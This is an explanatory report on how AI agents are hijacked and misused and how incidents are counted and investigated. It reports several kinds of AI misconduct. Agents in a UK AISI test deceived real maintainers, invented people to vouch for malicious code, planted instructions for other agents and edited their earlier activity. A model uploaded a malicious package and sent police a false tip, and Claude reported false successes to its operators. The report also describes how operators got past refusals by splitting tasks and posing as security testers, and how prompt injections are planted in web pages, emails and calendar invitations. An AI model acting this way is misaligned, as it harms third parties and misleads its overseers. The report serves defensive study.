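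Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* uses leaked data from over a thousand victims to measure how much the agents contributed. About half the victims had at least one of the three agents installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini's default limits on which folders it could search stopped almost a quarter of its attempts. In many other cases, the agent searched only the folder that contained Nx and returned harmless files.

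The attackers reworded their request at least twice during the attack. One version presented the search as an authorised security test, which led to more refusals.

The agents helped to steal data in less than a quarter of cases. The 20,000 files taken this way contained fewer than 100 valid secrets, while the whole leak contained over 2,000, so the agents probably accounted for only a few per cent of the secrets. The agents were convenient but not very useful, because ordinary code stole nearly all of them.

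The losses are much better documented than in the other supply-chain cases because the attackers published what they stole. They exposed secrets belonging to more than 1,700 users. In a second wave, they used stolen GitHub tokens to make public over 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts. A third wave exposed over 500 repositories belonging to a single organisation.

Part of this damage was avoidable. GitHub removed the first repositories quickly, but almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day later. Most of the roughly 50 large organisations that Wiz contacted did not know the attack had affected them.

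The theft also led to further break-ins. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) reports that attackers gained full administrator rights over one company's Amazon cloud account in less than 72 hours. They started from a compromised npm package that Google Cloud links to QUIETVAULT, its name for the Nx malware. Once the attackers had valid credentials, they no longer needed the victim's coding agent.

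### Spies with their own agent

An attacker can also run the agent directly. Anthropic's November 2025 report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a group that the company detected in mid-September and believed was working for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, connected to common hacking tools, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

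The operators got around Claude's refusals by splitting the attack into innocent-looking tasks and claiming to work for a security company testing its clients' defences. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen credentials and sorted the data it found. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people made four to six important decisions in each operation, such as whether to start exploiting a weakness.

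The group broke into only a small number of its targets. Claude also reported false successes, such as credentials that didn't work or "secret" information that was already public, so the operators had to check its results.

State hackers have broken into similar organisations for decades without an agent, so the agent was not necessary for any single break-in. It may have been necessary for the scale, because attacking 30 organisations at once would otherwise have taken a much larger team. The 80–90% figure doesn't show whether it was, because it only measures how the group divided the work. Without Claude, the same people might have used other software or attacked fewer targets.

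Anthropic had unusually good evidence about the agent because it could read the operators' instructions and Claude's replies. It could see less of what happened inside the victims' systems. It confirmed that some intrusions succeeded and that the attackers took data, but it named no victims and did not say how much they lost. It also published no technical details that would let outsiders look for the same attackers in their own records, so the attribution to China depends on Anthropic's own statement. The company had a commercial interest in presenting Claude as a powerful tool that defenders need too, though it also had to admit that its safeguards had failed.

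### Later in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers further misuse of Claude up to August, but the people responsible again ran the agent themselves. The most recent well-documented case of a hijacked agent or malicious add-on is the skill that CERT-EU reported in June.

This is weak evidence that such attacks have become rarer. Almost three weeks passed between the planted issue and the altered Cline package, and the credential theft became certain only when someone used the credential in public. A thief who used a stolen credential to read private files might go unnoticed for much longer. Even a victim who noticed the theft might see only a valid login and never trace it to an agent.

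## Counts from the field: web scans, incident databases and surveys

Case reports cover only the attacks that somebody noticed and wrote about. Researchers have tried to estimate how common such attacks are by searching the web for planted instructions, collecting incidents in databases, and surveying companies about what happened to them.

An attack through a web page does harm only if five things happen in order. Someone plants an instruction on a page, an agent reads the page, the agent follows the instruction, the action goes through, and someone suffers a loss. The expected number of losses is therefore

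pages read by agents × share with a planted instruction × share of those that hijack the agent × share of hijacks in which the action goes through × share of actions that cause a loss

Each share needs a denominator. A thousand planted pages would be alarming out of ten thousand, but not out of a billion.

### Four searches of the web

Google searched for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion web pages. It first looked for typical phrases, such as those telling a model to ignore its instructions. Most matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Google then used its Gemini model to check whether the text fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. Google doesn't say how many planted instructions remained.

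In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, covering 1.2 billion addresses, for 3,963 phrases and got 27,860 matches. After two reviewers sorted these, 12,075 remained, on 9,676 pages, so about eight pages in a million contained a planted instruction. The pages were on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or one in 87,000.

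Two security companies published examples instead of rates. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten sites that Forcepoint found by searching for four phrases. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) presents twelve cases and a scam advertisement from data that the company's security products collect.

| Search | Material searched | Confirmation | Main aims of the instructions | Agents known to have obeyed outside tests |
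|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Common Crawl, 2–3 billion pages per snapshot | Gemini, then people | Pranks, promotion, keeping AI away | None |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, plus two other sources | Two reviewers | Spoiling AI output, protecting content, exposing bots | None |
| Sewani | Public websites, number not given | "Verified", method not given | Ten examples, from payments to poems | None |
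| Unit 42 | Own telemetry, amount not given | Method not given | Irrelevant output, destroying data, getting past AI moderation | None |

Google and Forcepoint had reported instructions on web pages, but Freestone (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, wrote that they had reported attacks being executed against AI systems in production. Sewani invited the misunderstanding by concluding that in every case "a real-world action executes", without naming any agent that had acted.

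### Mostly pranks, protests and advertising

Khodayari and colleagues added more examples from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. They queried these directly for the phrases, so the extra examples say nothing about how common planted instructions are. The combined collection has 15,387 instructions, some with more than one aim:

| Aim | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Make the model produce rubbish, such as random numbers | 8,469 |
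| Protect personal information or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Expose bots, for example by asking any AI to include a certain word | 3,096 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Run a command, such as deleting files | 157 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Nine of the 13 data theft attempts targeted the model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and only four targeted other secrets. Google also found few attempts at theft, and its published example was a website author's experiment. The commands in the table are sabotage rather than attempts to spread malware. Phishing has no category, and the closest example is Unit 42's case of a page footer urging AI systems to recommend a phishing site that posed as a well-known betting platform.

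Site operators wrote 80.6% of the instructions in the Common Crawl data, so most were not planted by intruders. Another 1.8% came from users, for instance in comments, and most of the rest were in material that a site hosts for others, such as job postings. An operator who tells AI crawlers to stay away is trying to control access to their own site, unlike a stranger who emails instructions to an office's AI assistant.

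The security companies' labels obscure this difference. Unit 42 rates severity by what the author apparently wanted, because it has little information about which attacks work. It therefore rates a hidden comment with instructions for an AI to delete its database as "critical", even if no agent with a database ever reads it. Data destruction makes up 14.2% of the intents in Unit 42's telemetry, whereas commands of every kind make up about 1% of Khodayari and colleagues' collection. The categories differ somewhat, and without Unit 42's totals we can't tell how many pages the 14.2% represents.

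Sewani calls everyone who wrote an example an attacker, including one who wanted a poem about corn. Another page's hidden text was labelled "AI funnies". Sewani takes the label for a disguise, though a joke seems the simpler explanation. The example classed as theft of an API key (a credential for using a service) also told the AI not to reveal "the flag", the usual word for the hidden answer in a hacking contest, so the page may be part of a puzzle.

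Some examples look criminal. The scam advertisement offered "military glasses" at a fake discount, and its page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this kind of attack fooling an ad-checking system in use. Both companies also found a page that told agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, but neither reports that anyone received the money.

### From pages to hijacked agents

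Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the instructions they had found, with each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of the 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text, which removes the formatting that would show that an instruction was hidden. With the full server response, the rate across all models was 0.2%. However, about a quarter of those runs ended in errors, often because the input was too long, so some of the apparent resistance was failure to finish the task.

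Recognising an attack didn't always prevent it. In six runs, the model warned about the instruction and obeyed it anyway.

These figures allow a rough calculation for data theft. Suppose agents read a billion pages chosen at random from those in the search. The 13 attempts at theft were on ten pages, and some of those may have come from the other two sources, so agents would come across such a page about eight times at most:

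1,000,000,000 × 10 ÷ 1,200,000,000 ≈ 8.3

That would be 0.13 hijacks per billion pages read at a success rate of 1.6%, or about seven at the 81% that CAISI's best attack achieved. The estimate is crude because agents don't read pages at random. Planted instructions were rarer on the most popular sites, which agents probably visit more often. But an attacker can also send a particular agent to a prepared page, and then it doesn't matter how rare planted pages are elsewhere.

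The test also covered only summaries. A model that inserts a silly word into a summary might still refuse to email a file, so the 1.6% measures influence on the model's output, not completed theft.

### What a search for phrases misses

A search for phrases addressed to an AI would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which read like a request to a person, and the message from "Dan" that fooled Varonis' test agent. The attacks these searches find are crude partly because crude attacks are the easiest to find this way. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions they found tried to replace the model's task, but many of the phrases they searched for are themselves attempts to replace the task.

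They describe their count as a lower bound. It leaves out instructions inside images, most instructions in other languages, and anything behind a login. A site can also show the planted text only to AI agents and give Common Crawl's crawler a clean page. Google notes that its search excluded most social media. No search of the public web covers private email, which is how an attacker would normally reach the office assistant.

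A loose definition can also make the count too high. Unit 42's own article opens with a directive telling AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes. A scan that counted every instruction to AI on a web page would include this directive, even though it is helpful.

The trend in malicious instructions is as uncertain as their number. Google found 32% more in February 2026 than in November 2025. Without the underlying counts, readers can't tell whether the number rose from 25 to 33, which might easily be chance, or from 2,500 to 3,300, which would be hard to explain by chance. One large site adding the same text to every page could also produce the increase.

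Khodayari and colleagues checked older copies of the pages where they had found instructions in October 2025. An instruction was already present in 65.8% of the surviving copies from a year earlier and 93.1% of those from three months earlier, so planted instructions often last a long time. The increase between those figures is not evidence that planted instructions became more common, because the sample leaves out any page whose owner had removed one before October 2025.

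### Attack tools for sale

Underground forums provide better evidence of criminal interest. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, describes tools for creating emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages that contain hidden instructions. Subscriptions start at around $150 a month.

One tool writes instructions in white text on a white background. Another produces an ordinary-looking non-disclosure agreement with a hidden instruction to send all spreadsheets to an outside address. Proofpoint doubts that agents would process that instruction, because of where it sits in the file. The calendar tool may be more dangerous, because the invitation in Proofpoint's example appeared in the victim's calendar before the victim accepted it. An assistant that summarises the day's meetings would read the attacker's text. Sellers were also planning to put instructions into online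 advertisements, which would appear on sites the attacker doesn't control.

All of this was aimed at data theft, unlike the pranks on the open web, and three of the four tools create material that web searches mostly don't cover. But an advertisement shows only that somebody is offering a tool. Proofpoint doesn't say how many buyers or victims there were, and sellers on criminal forums have reason to exaggerate. The price, less than a third of what Atomic Stealer costs to rent, is also hard to interpret. Buyers may expect to earn less, or white text may simply be easy to produce.

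Proofpoint, which filters email for businesses, had not seen hidden text in emails used regularly or on a large scale, and it would be more likely than most to notice. It suspects criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. In November, *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) still described the July findings as showing no widespread exploitation.

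### When a demonstration becomes an incident

Incident databases are meant to collect events that have already done harm. The OECD's monitor separates incidents, where an AI system has led to harm, from hazards, where it plausibly could. It lists Capsule Security's findings about Copilot Studio and Agentforce as an incident.

The entry should have been labelled "Hazard". It credits the discovery to Capsule and names no criminal, victim or loss, yet it gives "Economic/Property" as the type of harm and businesses as those affected. Microsoft lists the Copilot Studio flaw as not exploited. According to the AI-generated explanation, the flaws were "exploited in practice (not just theoretical)" and data got out, but this is true only in the narrow sense that the attacks worked on real products.

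The explanation also treats the fact that data leaked "despite patches" as a sign of real harm. Microsoft made its patch in response to the research, so the leak in Capsule's test can't show that the patch failed. A person checking the entry would probably have noticed this. The OECD warns that the monitor's information does not represent its official views, but people who download the entries and count them can easily miss that warning.

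In a count of that kind, Capsule's demonstration would count the same as the Cline compromise, which involved a real attacker. One event can also appear several times. The altered Cline package has two entries in OSV and another in the AI Incident Database, so anyone who adds up the databases without matching entries would count it three times.

### Surveys of companies

The most widely quoted figure comes from *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), in which 65% of survey respondents reported at least one incident related to AI agents in the past year. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January. Token Security, which sells security for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

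The description of the 65% changes from one account to the next:

| Account | What the 65% experienced |
|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance's press release | "AI agent-related incidents" |
| Token Security | A security incident involving an AI agent "or autonomous workflow" |
| Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* | Cybersecurity incidents that agents caused |

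The first description would cover an agent that deletes the wrong folder, and the second might cover an automated script with no language model in it. Neither description requires an attacker, and the press release doesn't divide the incidents by cause, so the 65% figure doesn't show how many incidents, if any, involved one.

The damage figures have the same problem. In the release, 61% reported data exposure, 43% disruption and 35% financial losses. These are shares of the organisations that had an incident, according to The Paypers, so about 40% of all respondents reported data exposure (0.65 × 0.61) and about 23% reported financial losses. Data exposure includes cases where nobody hijacked the agent, as when one at Meta showed a file to the wrong colleague.

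Another result is hard to believe. About 270 respondents had had at least one incident, yet none said that an incident had caused no material harm to the business. Such a broad definition should have captured at least a few trivial incidents. Perhaps people reported only the incidents that had done harm, or perhaps the questionnaire made "no impact" an awkward answer.

A second survey came out the same week. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), commissioned by the agent security company Zenity, reports that 47% of organizations had a security incident involving an agent. The sample was 445 people, according to Claw Times. If both surveys used random samples, each percentage would have a margin of error of about five points, so chance would not explain the 18-point gap between them. Differences in how the questions were worded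 and who was surveyed are more likely explanations. People who have had trouble with agents may also be more willing to answer questions about them.

In the Zenity survey, 53% of respondents said their agents had exceeded their intended permissions. An agent can do that without an attacker, so a good part of the incidents in both surveys may have been accidents. It would help to ask companies whether outside content had misdirected the agent, whether an add-on was malicious, and what evidence they had for their answers.

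### Too few and too many

The counts cover the five links of the chain very unevenly:

| Link | Count from the field | Out of how many |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction planted | 9,676 pages (Khodayari and colleagues); no totals from Google or Unit 42 | 1.2 billion addresses |
| Page read by an agent | None | Unknown |
| Agent hijacked | None, only 81 successes in tests | 5,200 test runs |
| Action completed | None | Unknown |
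| Loss suffered | 35% of organisations with an incident (Cloud Security Alliance) | About 270 respondents, with accidents and attacks mixed together |

Real attacks are probably missing from all of these sources. Victims can't report thefts they never noticed or never traced to an agent. Many companies also keep quiet about incidents they don't have to disclose, so databases that depend on press coverage miss them.

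Repetition, by contrast, inflates the numbers. In Khodayari and colleagues' combined collection, a single template accounts for 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts, which suggests one operator or one piece of server software. Google searched the same archive as they did, so the two searches probably found many of the same pages. Forcepoint's PayPal example is also one of Unit 42's twelve cases. The four reports, published within a few months, are therefore not fully independent confirmations, because they partly describe the same websites.

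Repetition and loose labels inflate the web count of crude instructions on public pages, while the attacks it misses are more likely to be careful ones through private channels. These errors don't cancel out, so multiplying the count by a correction factor would not give the number of thefts.

The companies that run the agents can best fill in the middle of the table. A provider knows how many emails and pages its agents read, and its filters already flag some of them as attacks. It could publish how many it flags per million, and how often the agent then made a tool call its user had not asked for. The count would omit attacks the filters miss, but it would include private email and give a rate.

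## Investigations: the records needed to show what an agent did and who caused it

When an agent harms someone, an investigator has to find out what the agent did and who, if anyone, made it do so. The evidence is usually scattered among the victim, the services the agent used, the agent's operator, and the provider of its language model.

### One phishing message, four sets of records

In an invented case, a supplier's bookkeeper gets an email from an office worker who uses an AI assistant. The email links to a new payment portal, where the bookkeeper enters a password. The next day, somebody uses the password to change the supplier's bank details.

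The bookkeeper still has the email, and the supplier's systems recorded the later login, so there are records that the message arrived and that it worked. The email passed sender authentication, so it came from the worker's company. But the worker, the assistant or a thief with the worker's password could have written it.

The mail service's log shows that the sender used the assistant's access token from the server where the assistant normally runs, so a stolen password is unlikely. The worker might still have asked the assistant to send the email.

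The operator, which may be the worker's employer or the assistant's vendor, can check this in the harness's log. At 9:00 the worker asked for a summary of the unread mail. At 9:01 the assistant opened an email from an unknown address that contained the link, and at 9:02 it called the tool for sending mail, with the bookkeeper's address and the same link. This sequence makes hijacking by far the best explanation.

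The model provider may have the exact text that reached the model, the model's reasoning before the call, and the model version. These records could help explain why the model obeyed the planted text. The provider may also be able to search for that text in other customers' traffic, which the other three can't do.

None of the four knows who planted the text. The trail leads to an email account that may be under a false name. The reconstruction of the Cline compromise similarly ended at an anonymous GitHub account.

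Investigators also have to match the records to each other. Timestamps may not be enough, because clocks differ and a busy assistant may send several emails a minute. If the harness saves the message ID that the mail service returns, an investigator can match a tool call to the exact email in the bookkeeper's inbox.

### What each record answers

| Record | Usual holder | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
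| Text the agent read, and its source | Operator, model provider | Did someone plant an instruction, and where? |
| Tool calls with their arguments (the settings for each call) | Operator | What did the agent try to do, and what had it just read? |
| Identity and permissions used | Operator, service | Whose authority did the agent use, and what else could it reach? |
| Outbound traffic | Operator, service | What left, and where did it go? |
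| Versions of the model, harness and add-ons | Model provider, operator | Had anything changed, and can anyone repeat the event? |
| Proof of receipt or execution | Victim, receiving service | Did the action have any effect? |

Investigators can often learn more by comparing two records than by reading either alone. If the outbound traffic contains something that no tool call specified, such as the hidden copies that postmark-mcp sent, they should suspect an add-on. If the harmful request is in the user's instructions, either the user is the attacker or something is posing as the user, as the Nx malware did.

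If the request is in neither the instructions nor anything the agent read, the agent may have come up with the action on its own. This is the hardest conclusion to support, because a single web page missing from the log could have contained the request.

Proof that code ran also needs interpretation. When Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI during a test, 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them. A count of installations would therefore have exaggerated the number of victims. But one scanner leaked a credential, which the model used to get into its owner's live database.

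### A framework for finding causes

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods that investigators use in fields such as aviation, where an accident usually has a chain of causes. They sort the causes of an agent incident into three types:

- *System factors* are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next, such as its training, its standing instructions and its harness.
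- *Contextual factors* belong to the particular case. They include the task, the tools and the information the agent received.
- *Cognitive errors* are faults in what the agent did with its input. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out an action wrongly.

Ezell and colleagues use the last label only to describe faults visible in the agent's output, without implying that the agent thinks like a person.

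The phishing case has causes of all three types. The harness let the planted text through, the assistant had a tool that could write to anyone, and the model treated a stranger's text as a request from its user. Each cause suggests a different repair, often by a different party.

Ezell and colleagues also describe which records help identify each kind of cause. The user's prompts and the outside text help identify contextual factors, and the harness's logs help identify system factors. The model's reasoning and actions can help identify all three kinds. An operator that keeps only the prompts, the outside text and the harness's logs may therefore be able to prove that its agent received a planted instruction but not explain why the agent followed it.

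Public accounts of the EchoLeak attack describe its path in detail, but they don't establish whether Copilot failed to recognise the planted text as hostile or recognised it and complied anyway. Better recognition would fix only the first fault. Khodayari and colleagues observed the second in models that warned about an instruction and then obeyed it. To find out which fault Copilot had, investigators would need the attacker's email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the change logs for Microsoft's defences.

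Such detailed investigations are still rare. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls incident analysis in AI safety "nascent" and points out that collecting reports alone does not reduce risk.

### The AISI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real people and organisations during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). No outside attacker was involved. AISI had transcripts of the agents' work, so the case is useful for judging what investigators can establish from such records.

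According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents' task was to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI ran seven models on two such networks, 122 times in all. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds the number of runs in which its own model went too far:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
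|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which offered malicious code to a real open-source project. The agent invented people to vouch for the code and wrote to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run it. It also planted instructions for other AI agents. Another behaviour linked several runs. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

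A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. According to the technical report, parts of which Willison (2026) reproduces, a suspicious member of the public ran the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. This precaution helped prevent harm, because the same test on an ordinary computer could have been a serious break-in.

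AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had deliberately switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. No agent escaped from its sandbox. The instructions did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible to solve within its intended scope.

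Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions. The conditions explain how the agents could reach real people, but only partly explain why the agents attacked them. Some agents went too far even with correct instructions, and most runs stayed within bounds. The difference between the two models' results also suggests that the choice of model mattered, though the runs were not fully independent because later agents reused earlier agents' accounts.

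#### How the traffic gave it away

On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code proposal. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Over the following days, they searched the transcripts of all 122 runs with software and by hand.

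The unsanctioned actions began on July 25, three days before the alert. UK AISI says it had general monitoring of its systems but none built to watch the evaluation as it ran. If the agent had used an ordinary connection throughout, the attack might have continued until somebody on GitHub traced it.

#### What the transcripts settled

To outsiders, the attack looked like the work of a human criminal. The project's maintainer saw one contributor offering malicious code and another vouching for it. The visible evidence was also incomplete, because the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly challenged the code.

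The transcripts showed that both contributors were the same agent and that nobody had told it to deceive anyone. It was trying to complete its task and had apparently mistaken the project for part of the exercise.

If another company's coding agent had followed the planted instructions, that company's records would have correctly shown an ordinary hijacking by an unknown attacker. Only AISI's transcripts could have shown that the attacker was an agent in a government test.

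AISI also published the agents' prompt. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier concludes from it that the models had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them. Without the prompt, an investigator could not have told whether the agents had disobeyed their instructions or the instructions had left a gap. Still, a human tester would probably not need a written rule against deceiving strangers to get malware into their software.

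The transcripts did not show whether the agent knew its targets were real. Clearer information about its surroundings should help if the agent was honestly mistaken, but may change little if it knew or didn't care.

### What a model says about itself

Investigators can read a model's reasoning or ask it about its actions. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026*, did both in simulated copies of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser extent.

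Anthropic had already corrected a conclusion of this kind. In July 2026, it said that Claude models had attacked real systems in three earlier tests, including the one with the PyPI package, apparently because they believed the systems were simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them.

Researchers showed each tool output from the PyPI incident, without its context, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly identified the system as real for only about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the signs, but it interpreted them differently during the task.

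The model's answers also depended on how the researchers asked. It acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of answers, but in 27% when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read. These results show that investigators can't rely on the model's account to establish the cause, though they don't prove that it lied. Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

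The same problem can defeat automatic monitoring. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, and it would have missed the PyPI incident because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. In a hijacking, the attacker can also influence the model's explanation. In EchoLeak, for example, the planted text included an instruction to Copilot not to mention the email. Tool calls and traffic logs are better evidence of what happened because they don't depend on the model's account.

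### Replays

An investigator with good records can also restart the agent from a saved point, change one thing and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic did this for the PyPI incident. Hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to say so, but hardly changed its actions. Telling it outright in one line that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route in every replay, though in 22% of these replays it still looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

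A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped the model in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. This suggests that the agent's own recent actions make it more likely to continue what it was doing, which nobody could have learned from the original transcript alone.

Replays vary, however, and the original event was only one possible outcome. In another of the incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. In most replays it kept attacking, so the original run made the model look safer than it was.

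An investigator can just as easily clear a planted email that did cause the attack. If the email hijacks an agent 10% of the time, there is about a one in eight chance that none of 20 replays will reproduce the hijacking. Running the agent both with and without the planted text is a better test. Suppose the agent sends the phishing message in 6 of 50 replays with the text and in none of 50 without it. If the text made no difference, the chance that all six would fall in the first group is only about 1 in 75.

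This comparison works only if the investigator can still run the same model in the same harness and the tools respond as they did in the original run. Anthropic, which used a Claude model to simulate some tool outputs, warns that its replays may be unrepresentative. Many of the replays also began after the original run had gone wrong, so the model may have continued what it was already doing.

### A false tip and a late discovery

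Records are useful only if somebody looks at them in time. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes Claude submitting sensitive forms, exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessing data that required a fee or an access token, and working around the limits of its web-fetching tool.

In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18, it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police an invented tip about a person "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting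 anything destructive, but did not prohibit using forms.

The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The notification came 81 days after the tip, which is closer to three months.

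The website had the tip all along, but presumably nothing in it pointed to an AI company. Anthropic could connect the tip to Claude only after it noticed what Claude had done. Neither could have understood the event from its own records without the other's help or a lot of luck.

Searches of old transcripts can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search for attacks on real systems covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. It missed an incident because Claude had also had access in some transcripts outside that set. For the second search, software selected 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts for Claude to review. This search found no further incidents as severe as the four Anthropic already knew of, but it could not rule out milder ones.

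Anthropic says that the cases in its October report had minimal impact. Police records support this for the tip. The claim is harder to check for the other organisations because Anthropic did not name them, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic notified each government agency involved, but any organisation it overlooked can't easily use the report to search its own logs.

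### Privacy and retention

The 81-day delay would have been a serious problem if a customer's assistant had sent the tip. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Under the 30-day rule, the provider would have deleted its copy on August 17, 51 days before the police heard about the tip. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered some customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing.

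Keeping everything for longer puts more private data at risk. A complete log of a mail assistant contains a second copy of much of the mailbox, including messages from people who never agreed to be logged, so thieves would want it as much as the mailbox.

Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if an investigation needs them. Riskier uses, such as letting an agent make purchases, would justify longer storage from the start. Public incident reports could contain redacted logs, and investigators could get fuller versions on request.

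A harness could also save only a fingerprint of each email, a short code that is computed from the text and would almost certainly change if the text changed. This would let an investigator confirm that an email still in the mailbox is the one the assistant read. It would help little if the attacker had told the assistant to delete the email.

Legal uncertainty also discourages good records. Companies under-report incidents partly because they are unsure what they may share and whether a detailed account could make them liable.

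### Proposals for agent identity and logging

If an agent acts through its user's account, the service's log may not show which of them acted. Giving the agent its own identity, as Microsoft Entra now allows, fixes this, provided the log also records which person the agent was working for. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording how an agent got access to each tool, for instance through the user's credentials, the developer's credentials, or an account the agent created itself.

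Actions are difficult to attribute when the agent created the account itself. In the AISI incident, the agent made its own GitHub accounts, and later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left. An identity scheme at the company running the agent would not have labelled these accounts, and several agents could share a single account name. Even a correct identity shows only which agent acted, not whether a stranger's text had misdirected it.

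Ezell and colleagues want developers and operators to keep the inputs and outputs of every component, with timestamps and identifiers that connect them. They also want change logs for each new version and a record of each tool's state before and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Keeping these records is mostly ordinary engineering, but getting access to them is harder because developers have the best records and little incentive to share unflattering findings.

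Outside investigators can help if they get enough access. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate its four incidents for an initial eight weeks. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. AISI also plans to have METR review its own incident. However, these investigations require the agreement of the organisation being investigated.

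Public databases could at least record which evidence is missing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events, labels the agent's role, the mechanism and the outcome, and marks unavailable information. Of 336 events in which an agent based on generative AI acted, 81 (24%) involved actual harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that this share reflects which events they collected and does not measure the risk of using an agent.

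Governments could require more. In January 2026, NIST asked industry how to detect incidents in deployed agents, how to monitor the environments they act in, and whether privacy law gets in the way. It also asked how to manage agents' interactions with login systems and track the volume of agent traffic on the open internet. The notice does not propose a standard for identity or logs.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. Under a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, these reports would include the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable", so a provider that had kept few logs would have little to report.
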